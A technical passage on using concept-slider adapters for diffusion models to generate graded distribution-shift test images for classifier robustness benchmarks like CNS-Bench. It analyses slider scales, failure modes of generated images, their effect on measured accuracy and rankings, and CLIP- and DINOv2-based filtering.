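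ε*(xₜ, c) = ε̂(xₜ, c) + η ( ε̂(xₜ, c₊) − ε̂(xₜ, c) )

With η = 1, this is the original model's prediction for "fox in snow", and the adapter learns to make that prediction when the prompt contains only "fox". The loss printed in the paper has no subtracted term, so the training target is the sum of the two predictions. That sum is roughly twice the noise, and an adapter trained on it would hardly generate usable pictures. The printed formula is probably incomplete, since the paper describes the adapters as capturing the direction between the two descriptions.

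### From one strength to many

The loss trains the adapter at a single strength, s = 1. At s = 0 the model is unchanged by construction, and training covers no other value. The scale still works as a rough dial, because a small change to the weights has a nearly proportional effect on the prediction:

ε̂(s) ≈ ε̂(0) + s ( ε̂(1) − ε̂(0) ) ≈ ε̂(0) + sη ( ε̂(c₊) − ε̂(c₋) )

Doubling s should therefore have about the same effect as retraining with a doubled η. Gandikota and colleagues report that it does strengthen the edit in the same way, without retraining.

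For larger changes, the proportionality no longer holds. *SliderEdit++* (Zarei, Nag and colleagues, 2026) examined sliders for image editors that are also trained only at their end points, and found that equal steps in the slider value often caused very unequal changes in the picture. In one example, hair changed colour almost all at once. Such training does not constrain the values in between, so two adapters can agree at both ends but behave quite differently between them. Long training makes the changes more uneven because it increases the adapter's spectral norm, the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch an input. A small change in scale then grows as it passes through the layers, until the picture changes abruptly instead of gradually.

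Unlike an editor slider that stays between 0 and 1, CNS-Bench extrapolates beyond the trained strength, using scales of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5. The shift becomes easy to see at these scales. Of the benchmark's six scales, only 0.5 lies between the unchanged model and the trained strength.

### The CNS-Bench recipe

The eight styles are cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo. The six weather shifts are snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm, and the prompt for each includes the word "heavy".

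| Setting | Value in CNS-Bench |
|---|---|
| Generator | Stable Diffusion 2.0 with learned ImageNet* words |
| Training descriptions | "(class)" and "(class) in (shift)" |
| Adapters | 100 classes × 14 shifts = 1,400 |
| Images per adapter | 50 seeds × 6 scales = 300 |
| Images before filtering | 1,400 × 300 = 420,000 |
| Sampler | DDIM, 100 steps, guidance weight 7.5 |
| Steps with the adapter active | the last 75 |
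| Training cost | 1–2 GPU hours per adapter, about 2,000 in total |
| Generation cost | 10–20 minutes per adapter, about 350 GPU hours in total |

The total includes each base image 14 times. A base image depends only on the class and the seed, which runs from 1 to 50, so there should be only 5,000 different base images alongside the 350,000 shifted ones.

Most of the GPU time comes from training a separate adapter for each class. One adapter per shift would have taken 14 to 28 GPU hours at the same rate. Dünkel and colleagues chose separate adapters so that each could learn how a shift affects its class, including the confounders that accompany the shift in the real world. Snow, for example, looks different on a mailbox than around a fox. The adapters also have to work with the learned ImageNet* words.

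Including these confounders is reasonable for a benchmark that should resemble the world. It is less suitable for isolating the effect of snow, because a class-specific adapter can add anything that the generator associates with that class in snow. The recipe also treats all combinations of class and shift alike, although the classes include jellyfish, eels and submarines. The generator was presumably trained on few pictures of a jellyfish in a sandstorm, so its predictions for that prompt are a poor guide for training an adapter.

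A tester may not need trained adapters. Gandikota and colleagues compared their sliders with prompt-to-prompt, which LANCE uses for editing, and with a baseline that starts from the plain prompt and adds the new description's noise prediction partway through generation. The table shows the increase in CLIP similarity to a description of the change, where higher means a stronger edit, and LPIPS, a perceptual distance from the original image, where lower means that more of the original remains.

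| Attribute | Prompt-to-prompt | Prompt added partway | Slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.10 / 0.15 | 3.14 / 0.13 | 3.93 / 0.06 |
| Hair | 3.45 / 0.15 | 5.14 / 0.15 | 5.59 / 0.10 |
| Sky | 0.43 / 0.15 | 1.55 / 0.14 | 1.56 / 0.13 |
| Rust | 7.67 / 0.25 | 6.67 / 0.18 | 7.60 / 0.09 |

The rust row is the clearest evidence for sliders, because there they produced nearly the same change as prompt-to-prompt while altering the picture much less. For the sky, which is closest to a weather shift, the slider and the added prompt were almost indistinguishable.

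Adding the prompt partway requires no training, and the tester can also vary its strength by multiplying the extra prediction by any number. A guided sampler already makes two predictions per step. A third prediction in 75 of 100 steps would raise the number of network passes by 37.5%, from 200 to 275. For CNS-Bench, this would have added around 130 GPU hours of generation and avoided the 2,000 hours of training. Sliders make more sense when testers reuse them for many more images, or when preservation prompts matter. In the age test, the added prompt changed race or gender in 38% of images, compared with 36% for the slider without preservation terms, so most of the slider's advantage there came from those terms, not the adapter itself.

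### When to switch the adapter on

Keeping the adapter off for the first 25 steps protects the layout but weakens the shift. Gandikota and colleagues measured this trade-off on 2,500 images by holding the scale fixed and varying when they switched the adapter on. Diffusion timesteps run from 1,000 (pure noise) down to 0. Switching the adapter on near 1,000 gave the strongest edits but changed the original picture most, and switching it on later reduced both effects. On average, they found the best balance between timesteps 750 and 850.

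CNS-Bench's choice of the last 75% corresponds to timestep 750, the conservative end of that range. Dünkel and colleagues activated the adapters for the last 85% and raised the maximum scale to 3.0 for a separate set of images covering the ten object categories of OOD-CV, a collection of real photographs. They thought these sliders were more robust, possibly because the categories are more common in the data used to train CLIP and Stable Diffusion.

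The switch-on point and the scale partly compensate for each other. A tester who starts later can use a higher scale before the layout breaks down, but the higher scale is also more likely to distort the object's appearance. A late start probably weakens some shifts more than others. The model can add snow to a fox whose outline is already fixed, but a convincing plush toy needs rounder limbs and a larger head, which the model would have to decide early. The effect of a scale also depends on the switch-on point, so scale 2.0 in the main benchmark is a different treatment from scale 2.0 in the OOD-CV images.

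### What the scale measures

To find the smallest scale at which a classifier fails on a picture, a tester needs the picture to become steadily snowier as the scale rises. Dünkel and colleagues checked this by testing whether the CLIP similarity between each image and the shift increased when they raised the scale by 0.5. It increased in 73% of cases, averaged over all shifts.

CLIP similarity increased in 73% of steps, clearly more than the 50% expected if the scale had no effect. But this doesn't fully support the conclusion that a greater slider weight gives a more severe shift. There are four half-unit steps from 0.5 to 2.5. If each had an independent 73% chance of an increase, similarity would rise at every step in only 0.73⁴, or 28%, of the image sequences. Some of the apparent reversals must be measurement error, since CLIP similarity is poor at distinguishing small differences in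 the amount of snow. The check can't separate these errors from images in which the snow really did decrease.

They also had people judge whether the shift was clearly identifiable:

| Shift scale | Shift clear | Shift unclear |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 24% | 76% |
| 1.5 | 49% | 51% |
| 2.0 | 76% | 24% |
| 2.5 | 84% | 16% |

This is better evidence that the scale works on average, because the order is right at all four levels and the result doesn't depend on CLIP. At 1.0 most pictures don't clearly show the shift, so a small loss of accuracy there isn't evidence that a classifier copes with mild snow. By the proportionality argument, pictures made at scale 1.0 with η = 1 should be about as snowy as those made with a "heavy snow" prompt. The late start presumably accounts for part of the shortfall, because the adapter misses the steps where it would have had the most influence.

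However, the percentages measure how many people can see the snow, so they level off once nearly everyone can, even as the amount of snow increases. The 8-point rise from 2.0 to 2.5 therefore doesn't mean that the last step added less snow than the 27-point step before it.

Equal scales are not comparable across shifts or classes either. Scale 1.0 applies the full change that an adapter learned, and the size of that change depends on how much the original model's two predictions differed. They may differ a lot for a fox in snow. If the generator largely ignores "in heavy dust" for some class, the predictions barely differ, and the adapter learns to do almost nothing. Training may also go further for one adapter than for another, which changes how sharply the image responds to the scale. Averaging over shifts hides these differences. If half the shifts became clear at 1.0 and half only at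 2.0, the average could look just as smooth as in the table above.

Even with identical adapters, fog and cartoon style have no common measure of severity. A statement such as "this classifier is more robust to fog than to cartoons at scale 2.0" therefore describes only the results on two particular sets of images. Comparing two classifiers on the same images at the same scale is much safer, because any oddity in the scale affects both.

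Measuring the image directly would give the scale a meaning that doesn't depend on the adapter. Gandikota and colleagues did this for a slider that enlarges eyes. They measured the eye region with a face-parsing network and found that its average area grew smoothly to 2.75 times its original size. A tester could calibrate a snow slider by estimating how much of the object is covered, then choosing a separate scale for each class that gives the same coverage. That would require a reliable detector of snow cover, which is harder than measuring eyes.

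### Moving the text embedding instead

Moving from one text embedding to another, the method that Dünkel and colleagues tried and abandoned, avoids training altogether. They followed Baumann, Krause and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous, Subject-Specific Attribute Control in T2I Models by Identifying Semantic Directions*, who take two contrasting prompts, such as "a young person" and "an old person", and subtract the vectors for the noun:

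Δe = e₊[person] − e₋[person]

They average this difference over many prompt pairs and add α · Δe to the noun's vector in a new prompt. Because only that vector changes, the method can age the woman in a picture without aging the man beside her, which an ordinary slider can't do.

Baumann and colleagues found two weaknesses that may explain some of the trouble in CNS-Bench. The embedding space is smooth only locally, and over longer distances they saw "phase changes", where most of the change happens within a short stretch of the path. Their directions also caused unrelated changes. For example, making a vehicle look more expensive could turn it to face another way.

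Weather shifts are also particularly awkward, because CLIP's text encoder computes the vector for a word from only that word and those before it. The vector for "fox" is therefore the same in "a fox" and "a fox in snow", so the difference at the noun is zero. The tester has to put the shift before the noun, as in "a snowy fox", or change the vectors of the whole prompt, which no longer restricts the shift to one object.

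Dünkel and colleagues support their choice of adapters only with example images. They report no figure for text directions to compare with the 73%, so the size of the advantage is unknown. They also tried only the simple difference, while Baumann and colleagues describe a second version that learns Δe by optimisation and is more robust. That version would be worth trying, if only because text directions take up so little space. Sridhar and Vasconcelos (2024), in *Prompt Sliders for Fine-Grained Control, Editing and Erasing of Concepts*, learn one embedding per concept, which takes up 3 KB, compared with 8,922 KB or more for a LoRA adapter. At those sizes, 1,400 adapters take up about 12.5 GB and 1,400 embeddings about 4 MB.

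### Adding two sliders

Real conditions such as snow and fog often occur together. Adding the terms of two trained adapters combines their shifts without further training. A grid in CNS-Bench combines the snow and cartoon shifts at three scales each. Gandikota and colleagues combined up to 50 sliders and still obtained coherent pictures.

A full test of one pair of shifts would be feasible. Five nonzero scales for each shift give 25 combinations, so 100 classes and 50 seeds would give 125,000 images. At three seconds per image, that is a little over 100 GPU hours. The test would show whether a classifier that tolerates snow and cartoons separately also tolerates them together, which tests of single shifts don't show.

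Adding the two terms in the weights does not necessarily combine their effects in the picture. The snow adapter was trained on pictures generated with the plain class prompt, most of them presumably photographic, and not on cartoons. It may therefore add photographic snow to a drawing or remove some of the drawn style. Even a single slider can change more than one thing. When Gandikota and colleagues increased "fine dining" in pictures of food, the portions also got smaller. If a second slider is meant to control quantity, the two will interfere.

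Zarei and colleagues measure such interference by moving one slider and recording how much the image's match with the other attribute's caption varies. In a snow and cartoon grid, the match with "cartoon" should stay constant along each line where only the snow changes. They also reduce interference during training by penalising any overlap in direction between the changes that two sliders make to the model's output. CNS-Bench trains its adapters separately, without this penalty.

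### Sliders for newer image models

Repeating the CNS-Bench recipe on a newer generator may not work. *Measured Sliders* (2026) trained sliders on Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1-dev. In its matched comparison on FLUX, moving a slider defined by text hardly changed the attribute, while moving one trained on measurements of the image changed it in the requested direction. The measurement-based method computes properties such as brightness, saturation or colour temperature from the generated picture, then adjusts the adapter until one property changes by the desired amount and the others stay the same. The scale therefore has a physical meaning from the start. But the method needs a differentiable measurement, a formula that lets the optimiser calculate how each weight affects the result. Such formulas are easy to write for brightness but much harder for a blizzard or a tattoo style.

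Most recent work adds a strength control to instruction-based editors instead. *Kontinuous Kontext* (2025) gives the FLUX.1 Kontext editor an additional input for the strength of an edit, which a small network translates into adjustments inside the model. According to the survey of such methods in *FlowSlider* (2026), the training data consist of original pictures, edited versions and intermediate images made by a morphing method. This trains the intermediate strengths directly, which *Concept Sliders* doesn't do. But the morphing method then determines what "half the snow" looks like, and its halfway image can show a half-faded snowdrift rather than a light snowfall. *FlowSlider* needs no training and controls the strength of the edit by changing the editor's predictions during sampling.

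*SliderEdit* (2025) criticises the need for a new adapter for every attribute, and trains one that works for any instruction. The adapter learns to cancel edits. At zero strength the edit goes ahead in full, at intermediate strengths it is partial, and at full strength the editor should behave as though the instruction had been "keep the image the same". For a benchmark the size of CNS-Bench, one adapter could replace 1,400, but it would not learn anything specific to a class.

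*SliderEdit* still leaves the intermediate strengths untrained, and *SliderEdit++* tries to correct that. Its main addition picks two random strengths α₁ and α₂ and requires the prediction at their midpoint to equal the average of the two predictions:

ε̂( (α₁ + α₂)/2 ) ≈ ½ ( ε̂(α₁) + ε̂(α₂) )

A function that satisfies this condition everywhere is a straight line, so equal steps in α give equal steps in the prediction. The picture can still change abruptly when the prediction changes evenly, so Zarei and colleagues impose the same condition on DINOv2 features of the estimated picture. A third term limits the spectral norm, which lets them train to completion. The original *SliderEdit* had to stop training early to stay smooth, which weakened its edits somewhat.

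They report an overall score 18.5% higher than the strongest competing method on *SlideBench*, which has five examples of each of 57 kinds of edit, including lighting, environment and style. Generation is roughly 3 to 20 times faster because the underlying editor needs only a few sampling steps. The score is the most direct measurement of progress in slider quality so far, but the same team designed the benchmark and the method, and a tester can't tell from a combined score how many jumps remain.

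The individual metrics are more useful to a tester than the total. One measures whether an edit grows steadily by having several vision-language models pick the stronger edit from neighbouring pictures shown in random order. Ties count as failures. This is a better check than CLIP similarity, which often misses small differences in strength, and a tester could apply it to the CNS-Bench sliders without any retraining. The continuity metric is exp(−σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the distances between neighbouring pictures. It penalises uneven steps only lightly. A slider that spreads a total change of 0.4 evenly over four steps scores 1, and one that makes the entire change in a single step still scores exp(−0.17) = 0.84. Zarei and colleagues also weight each score by the strength of the final edit, since a slider that does nothing would otherwise score 1 for continuity.

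When a shift is easier to show than to describe, a tester can train an adapter on pairs of pictures. Gandikota and colleagues train one adapter so that a negative scale reproduces the "before" pictures and a positive scale the "after" pictures. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) applies a similar idea to a current editor with very little training data, and switches the lights in a scene on or off by changing the sign of the adapter's weight. A tester could photograph a few places before and after dark and train a shift from those real pictures, although a toggle between two states does not by itself provide a graded scale.

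A strength-controlled editor looks like the better starting point for a new benchmark, mainly because it needs no training per class and can start from a real photograph. The tester would still have to check the order of the images for each shift and recalibrate the scale. They would also have to check the labels separately, because a sequence of edits can score high for steady and smooth progress even if it turns a fox into a snow-covered rock.

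## How generated test images go wrong

A picture labelled "fox" that shows only a snow-covered rock lowers a classifier's score, however well the classifier recognises foxes in snow. Other faults raise the score, and some do not change the average but make it look more precise than it is.

| Failure | What the picture looks like | Likely cause | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class lost | Snow or brushstrokes where the animal was | Shift scale too high | Too low |
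| Class partly present | Orange fur, but no recognisable head | Shift scale too high | Usually too low |
| Second object | A pickup with a snow plough on the front | The generator links the object to the class or the shift | Too low |
| Shift missing | Almost identical to the base image | The generator doesn't know the combination, or the adapter starts too late | Usually too high |
| Confounding shift | Snow, but also dimmer light | The two often occur together in the generator's training pictures | Usually too low, for the wrong reason |
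| Changed shape or layout | A different pose or outline from the base image | The shift acts on the early steps | Either direction |
| Artefacts | Extra legs, smeared textures | Shift scale too high, or a weak generator | Usually too low |
| Near-duplicates | The same pose and background for many seeds | Fine-tuning on very few pictures | Margin of error too small |

### Telling a failure from a hard picture

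Dünkel and colleagues attribute out-of-class images to the adapter, which distorts the class in the prompt when its weight is too large. The class can also fade gradually, so their annotators could mark an image as having only some characteristics of the class. These images are the hardest to judge, because a real blizzard also hides parts of a fox. A sensible test is whether something in the scene explains the missing part, such as snow in front of the legs. If the legs fade into the air with nothing covering them, the image contains a generation error and isn't a fair test of the classifier.

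A second object can make two labels correct. If the generator adds a plow to a pickup in heavy snow, the classifier can reasonably answer "snowplow", which is also an ImageNet class, but the test counts this as an error. Such cases are fairly easy to find because the wrong answers are concentrated on one label.

Images that fail to show the intended shift usually make the classifier look more robust than it is. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of base images right and 60% of visibly snowy ones. If half of the supposedly snowy images show no snow, it scores 75% on them, and the measured drop is 15 points instead of 30.

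Confounding shifts are harder to notice because each image may look fine on its own. If the snowy images are also darker, for example, a tester would notice only by comparing many of them with their base images. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't remove all the confounders that come from biases in CLIP's training data, so a tester can't always attribute a failure to the intended shift. Changes in shape or layout cause the same problem when they go in a consistent direction, and otherwise mostly add noise.

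Artefacts don't always make a picture useless. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, note that a digitally altered dog can look extremely unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal. Automatic measures of realism don't always separate recognisable pictures from unrecognisable ones. *TestifAI* (2026), a method for testing classifiers under combinations of image changes, uses kernel inception distance (KID), a close relative of FID, and its examples include recognisable and unrecognisable pictures with equal KID scores.

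Near-duplicates affect how much a score can tell a tester. If n images fall into groups of m near-duplicates, and ρ is the correlation between a classifier's results within a group, the effective number of images is

n_eff = n / ( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

With 50 images in groups of 5 and ρ = 0.8, this gives 50 / 4.2, or about 12. The true margin of error is then about twice what a tester would calculate from 50 images.

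Fine-tuning on a small collection makes this more likely. *Few-shot multi-token DreamBooth with LoRa for style-consistent character generation* (Pascual, Sesma-Sara and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to generate new characters in the style of 10 to 30 existing ones. Ordinary DreamBooth training mostly produced slight variations of the originals, even with LoRA. A tester who teaches a generator a rare class from a few photographs runs the same risk. CNS-Bench should be at less risk because its class words come from ImageNet's much larger training set, although Dünkel and colleagues warn that their data may include redundancies from Stable Diffusion itself.

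### How often the class disappears

CNS-Bench gives unusually detailed figures on how often generated images lose their class. Dünkel and colleagues generated 4,000 snow and cartoon images at each shift scale, using 100 classes and 20 seeds. They dropped every seed whose base image matched its class poorly or was already misclassified, which left 2,966 images per scale. They then used automatic checks and human annotators to count how many of these clearly showed their class.

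| Shift scale | Clearly in class | Remainder | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,955 | 11 | 0.4% |
| 1.0 | 2,906 | 60 | 2.0% |
| 1.5 | 2,740 | 226 | 7.6% |
| 2.0 | 2,498 | 468 | 15.8% |
| 2.5 | 2,110 | 856 | 28.9% |

Failures are rare at low scales and then accumulate quickly. The last half-unit step, to scale 2.5, adds 13 points to the failure rate. Over the same step, the share of images in which people could clearly see the shift rose by only 8 points, from 76% to 84%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because they come from different samples and the second covers all 14 shifts. Still, they suggest that raising the scale to 2.5 causes more images to lose their class than to gain clearly visible snow.

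The remainder includes pictures that show the class in part, so it overstates the share in which the class has vanished. One annotator's vote was enough to mark an image as out-of-class, which raises the count. The counts combine the snow and cartoon-style shifts, so a tester can't tell whether one of them causes most of the failures. These two shifts may not be typical of the other twelve, and Stable Diffusion 2.0 is an old generator.

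Screening the seeds probably matters more. It removed 1,034 of every 4,000 images, or 26%, leaving those that the generator drew most recognisably to begin with. Some of the removed images were presumably fine, since a classifier can be wrong about a good picture. If the removed seeds would have failed at least as often as the others at scale 2.5, a tester who doesn't check the base images can expect between 29% and 47% of the generated images to fail for these two shifts.

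### What invalid images do to accuracy

A classifier sometimes gives the expected label for an invalid image, so the earlier formula, (1 − q) · a, needs a second term. With p for the share of all invalid images and b for the classifier's accuracy on them, where a "correct" answer is one that matches the label,

measured accuracy = (1 − p)a + pb

At scale 2.5, roughly 29% of the CNS-Bench images are failures (p = 0.29). A classifier with an accuracy of a = 0.80 on valid images and b = 0.05 on failed ones would then score 0.71 × 0.80 + 0.29 × 0.05, or about 58%. It appears to have lost 22 points, although its accuracy on valid images hasn't changed. With the CNS-Bench failure shares at the other scales, it would score 79% at scale 1.0, 74% at 1.5 and 68% at 2.0.

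For comparison, once Dünkel and colleagues had filtered the images, none of the more than 40 classifiers in CNS-Bench lost over 19 points of accuracy at scale 2.5, averaged over all shifts. Failed images could therefore lower measured accuracy more than the shifts themselves do. Dünkel and colleagues also found that a ResNet-50 was significantly less accurate on unfiltered images than on the hand-labelled set, as the formula predicts.

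The value of b is a guess, and the size of the false loss depends on it. If half the remainder at scale 2.5 shows part of the class and the classifier gets half of those pictures right, b rises to about 0.28 and the measured accuracy to 0.65, so the false loss shrinks from 22 points to 15. To correct a score with the formula, a tester would need b for each classifier as well as p, and measuring b requires labelled invalid images. Once a tester has those labels, it is simpler to leave the invalid images out.

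The formula also covers images without the intended shift. For these, b is close to the accuracy on base images, so it is usually higher than a and makes the classifier look better than it is. Weak or missing shifts are most common at low scales, while lost classes are most common at high scales. The accuracy curve for unfiltered images therefore tends to be too flat at first and too steep later, and a tester may see a sudden breaking point when the classifier's accuracy actually falls steadily.

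### Why rankings can change

If b is the same for two classifiers, invalid images don't change which one scores higher, but they multiply the gap between the two scores by 1 − p. At p = 0.29, a true lead of 3 points becomes 2.1.

Invalid images can change the ranking of classifiers when some classifiers score higher on them than others. A classifier can score on an invalid image by guessing from the background. Suppose a picture labelled "hammerhead" shows only blue water because the shark has vanished. A classifier that has learned to associate blue water with hammerheads may still answer "hammerhead", and the test counts that as correct. A classifier that looks for the shark gives some other answer and is marked wrong.

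Let classifier A have a = 0.80 and b = 0.05, and let classifier B, which relies more on backgrounds, have a = 0.77 and b = 0.25. At p = 0.29, A scores 58% and B scores 62%, although A is 3 points better on valid images. In general, B overtakes A when

p > (a_A − a_B) / ( (a_A − a_B) + (b_B − b_A) )

Here the threshold is 0.03 / 0.23, or about 13%. At the CNS-Bench rates, B would overtake A between scales 1.5 and 2.0, and a tester might conclude that B copes better with heavy snow. This mistake is awkward because robustness tests should expose dependence on the background.

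One of the main findings of CNS-Bench is that the ranking of classifiers changes with the shift scale. Dünkel and colleagues filtered their images before calculating the rankings, so invalid images don't necessarily explain the changes. But the finding depends on the filter working well at high scales, where most failures occur.

Invalid images also accumulate among the errors that a tester is most likely to inspect. The share of errors that come from invalid images is

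p(1 − b) / ( p(1 − b) + (1 − p)(1 − a) )

With p = 0.29, a = 0.80 and b = 0.05, this is 0.276 / 0.418, or 66%. About two thirds of the apparent mistakes would come from invalid images, even though 71% of the images are valid. The CNS-Bench labels show a similar concentration of invalid images among those flagged as possible failures. At scale 2.5, several classifiers and CLIP couldn't clear 1,237 images, and people judged 856 of these (69%) not to be clear examples of the class.

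### Invalid inputs in software testing

Software engineers have studied this problem in test generators, which are programs that search for inputs on which a system fails. For an image classifier, the generator usually starts from a picture with a known label and changes it until the classifier's answer changes. The engineers then assume that the original label is still correct.

Riccio and Tonella checked that assumption for five generators and three tasks: handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and ImageNet. Two of 220 paid assessors looked at each picture. The study separately assessed whether people could confidently give the picture any label from the classifier's list and whether that label was still the original one. For example, a "5" that has turned into a clean "6" is recognisable but no longer matches its original label.

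Averaged over the generators, only 38% of the recognisable house-number pictures still matched their original label. The extreme case was Sinvad, which changes the internal vector from which a generative model generates the picture. People recognised a house number in 90% of its pictures, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit. A classifier that correctly identifies the new digit is marked wrong, so here too invalid images can lower the better classifier's score.

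Automatic checks didn't solve the problem. Riccio and Tonella used two that compress and reconstruct each picture, then reject it if the reconstruction is poor, which suggests the picture is unlike the training data. The checks accepted 84% of the pictures and agreed with people 78% of the time. Many of their mistakes were systematic. They rejected about two thirds of one generator's handwritten digits because the backgrounds weren't completely black, though people could read the digits easily. On ImageNet they accepted every picture, including some generated by Sinvad that people saw as incoherent patches of unrelated objects. Each patch had familiar textures, so the checks could reconstruct it easily. Neither check was designed to test whether the label had changed.

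Diffusion models draw better pictures, but their images can still lose the intended label. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA and searched for starting noise that led to misclassified images. For "teddy bear", people recognised a real-world object in 92–94% of the results, but only 49–56% of those still showed a teddy bear. For "pizza", 86–93% kept their label. The generator and search method were the same for both, so an average share of invalid images can hide large differences between classes. The search used a guidance weight of 1.4, compared with 3.5 for the starting images. Maryam and colleagues chose these values partly to keep the label during the search, although they also say that a lower weight loosens the link to the prompt.

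*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the generator to fool the classifier and tried to keep the original label by penalising pixel differences from the first image. Raters found the original class in 79% of the resulting images, compared with 46% and 29% for two earlier methods. The improvement over the weakest method looks real, but the study was small. Twenty people rated only four images from the method that scored 46% and 20 from each of the other two. Agreement between raters was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

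Weissl and colleagues also say that cartoon-like pictures are arguably not valid test inputs, even when the object is identifiable. But cartoon style is one of the shifts that CNS-Bench tests. A tester therefore has to decide what makes an image invalid before measuring how often invalid images occur.

These percentages come only from pictures that a classifier got wrong, and invalid images are heavily over-represented among errors, so none of them is a base rate for generated images. *DILLEMA* (2025), which edits existing images, drew its sample at random from everything it had generated. People found that 299 of 300 edited images in its classification test had kept their label. The sampling explains only part of the gap, because starting from real images presumably helped as well.

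In driving scenes, the road survived the edit in 98.9% of cases and vehicles in all of them, but pedestrians survived in only 84.6%. The pedestrian figure comes from just 13 usable answers, two of them negative. Still, an editor could plausibly lose a small, distant pedestrian more easily than a road, and losing the pedestrian matters more for a driving system.

### How often current generators miss the request

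Newer generators follow prompts more closely, but unusual requests still cause side effects. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested six recent image models, including GPT-image-1.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Preview, in *T2LSC-Bench*. Each prompt described an object, such as a vehicle or a shopfront, and the words to appear on it, which either suited the object or conflicted with it. If the words on a fire engine were "fresh bread", for example, loaves of bread elsewhere in the scene would count as semantic leakage.

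Across 7,160 images, leakage rose from 1.2% when the words suited the object to 18.1% when they conflicted with it. In both cases, about 9% of images did not have the correct words in the correct place. An automatic system made most of these judgements, which closely matched people's on a sample of 420 images.

Leakage is a kind of confounding shift. Its increase for conflicting requests is a problem for generated tests, which are most useful for combinations that photographers seldom capture. A submarine in a sandstorm, for example, is at least as unusual as a conflicting request for a fire engine that advertises bread. However, the 18.1% is not an estimate for weather or style, because Wang and colleagues chose their conflicts to provoke leakage and studied only written words.

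Leakage depends so heavily on the request that testers need an error rate for their particular shift, and a single rate for "current image models" would be of little use. *RBT4DNN* (2025) generates test images from written requirements with FLUX.1-dev. It had no precise specification to check the images against, so its authors inspected random samples from every model themselves.

Some of the leakage is easy to prevent. When Wang and colleagues added an explicit instruction not to let the words affect the object or the scene, leakage over all prompts fell from 16.6% to 8.4% and the text was no less accurate, though the benefit varied between models.

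## Filtering out failed images automatically

Careful prompting reduces the number of failed images but doesn't eliminate them, so testers also use a filter, which scores each image with a pretrained network and removes it if the score is too low. If the filter keeps an out-of-class image, the classifier usually looks worse than it is. Removing a valid but difficult image makes the classifier look better than it is.

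### A threshold on CLIP similarity

Vendrow and colleagues used two captions to filter each ImageNet* image. For a fox in the water, the captions are "a photo of a fox" and "a photo in the water". CLIP compares the image with each caption separately, and the filter keeps the image only if both similarities are high enough. A single caption that mentioned both the fox and the water could score fairly well on an image of water alone.

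To set the threshold for the class caption, Vendrow and colleagues compared each class's caption with ImageNet's 50 validation photographs of that class and took the 20th percentile of the scores, which is roughly the tenth-lowest. The threshold is therefore lower for classes that CLIP recognises poorly, because real photographs of those classes also get low scores. However, it would reject a fifth of the real photographs, so a score below it is rather weak evidence that an image is invalid.

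Generated base images pass this test more often than real photographs (92.6% compared with 80%). Stable Diffusion encodes prompts with a CLIP text encoder, and guidance pushes each image towards the prompt, so its images may match a CLIP caption unusually well without being better pictures.

Vendrow and colleagues had no real photographs with which to set the threshold for the shift, so they ranked the generated images by their similarity to the shift caption and inspected a few around each of several fixed percentiles. They chose the lowest percentile at which every inspected image showed the shift. The resulting threshold depends heavily on which images they happened to inspect. If they inspected five images per percentile, for example, a percentile at which only 80% of images show the shift would pass 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the time. A single bad image can also raise the threshold and remove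 many good images below it.

The yield is the share of images that pass both thresholds:

| Prompt | Shift threshold | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Base image, no shift | none | 92.6% |
| In bright sunlight | 0.124 | 89.9% |
| In the grass | 0.127 | 80.3% |
| In the snow | 0.160 | 73.2% |
| Oil painting | 0.214 | 67.2% |
| In the water | 0.163 | 60.1% |
| In the fog | 0.152 | 59.3% |
| In the rain | 0.173 | 48.3% |
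| Orange (class) | 0.216 | 41.0% |
| Embroidery | 0.259 | 33.0% |
| A person and a (class) | 0.181 | 29.9% |

The filter kept 60.1% of the "in the water" images. Those it removed include some without the object, some without water and some valid ones that CLIP scored low. Embroidery may have lost many valid images this way, because its class threshold comes from photographs and an embroidered fox probably matches "a fox" less closely than a photographed one does. Vendrow and colleagues found that crowdworkers recognised both the object and the shift more often in the filtered images than in the unfiltered ones. This shows that the filter removes bad images, but it doesn't show how many good ones are also removed.

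The filter also leaves different numbers of images for each class. Vendrow and colleagues score only classes with at least five remaining images, and they compute accuracy on base images from the same classes, which keeps the mix of classes from distorting the accuracy drop. The result for embroidery therefore covers only classes with enough usable embroidery images. A class with five images counts as much as one with fifty, although the standard error of a 75% accuracy is 19 points with five images and 6 points with fifty.

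### Adding comparisons with the base image

CNS-Bench has a resource that ImageNet* lacks, because every shifted image has a base image with the same seed and nearly the same layout. Dünkel and colleagues therefore combine two caption comparisons with two image comparisons:

| Comparison | Network | Valid images that may get a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted image with "A picture of a (class)" | CLIP | A fox partly hidden by snow, or a class that CLIP knows poorly |
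| Shifted image with "A picture of a (class) in (shift)" | CLIP | A clear fox with very little snow |
| Shifted image with its base image | CLIP | A fox in a very different style |
| Shifted image with its base image | DINOv2 | A fox whose shape or texture has changed a lot |

Each comparison has its own threshold, and the filter removes an image if at least two of the four scores are too low.

The image comparisons help most when CLIP represents the class poorly. For example, if CLIP associates "common newt" mainly with one colour of newt, a valid picture of a differently coloured newt will match the caption poorly at every shift scale, but it will still resemble its base image. DINOv2 was trained without captions, so the information it adds depends less on CLIP.

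A strong shift lowers the same similarities even when the class is still clear. A plush fox should differ from a photographed fox in nearly every detail. Both image scores may then fall below their thresholds, and the filter will remove the picture even if both captions match it well. This is more likely at high scales, where the shift changes more of the picture. The filter could instead require one low caption score and one low image score before removing a picture. That would keep the plush fox and the unusual newt, but probably also more images that have lost their class.

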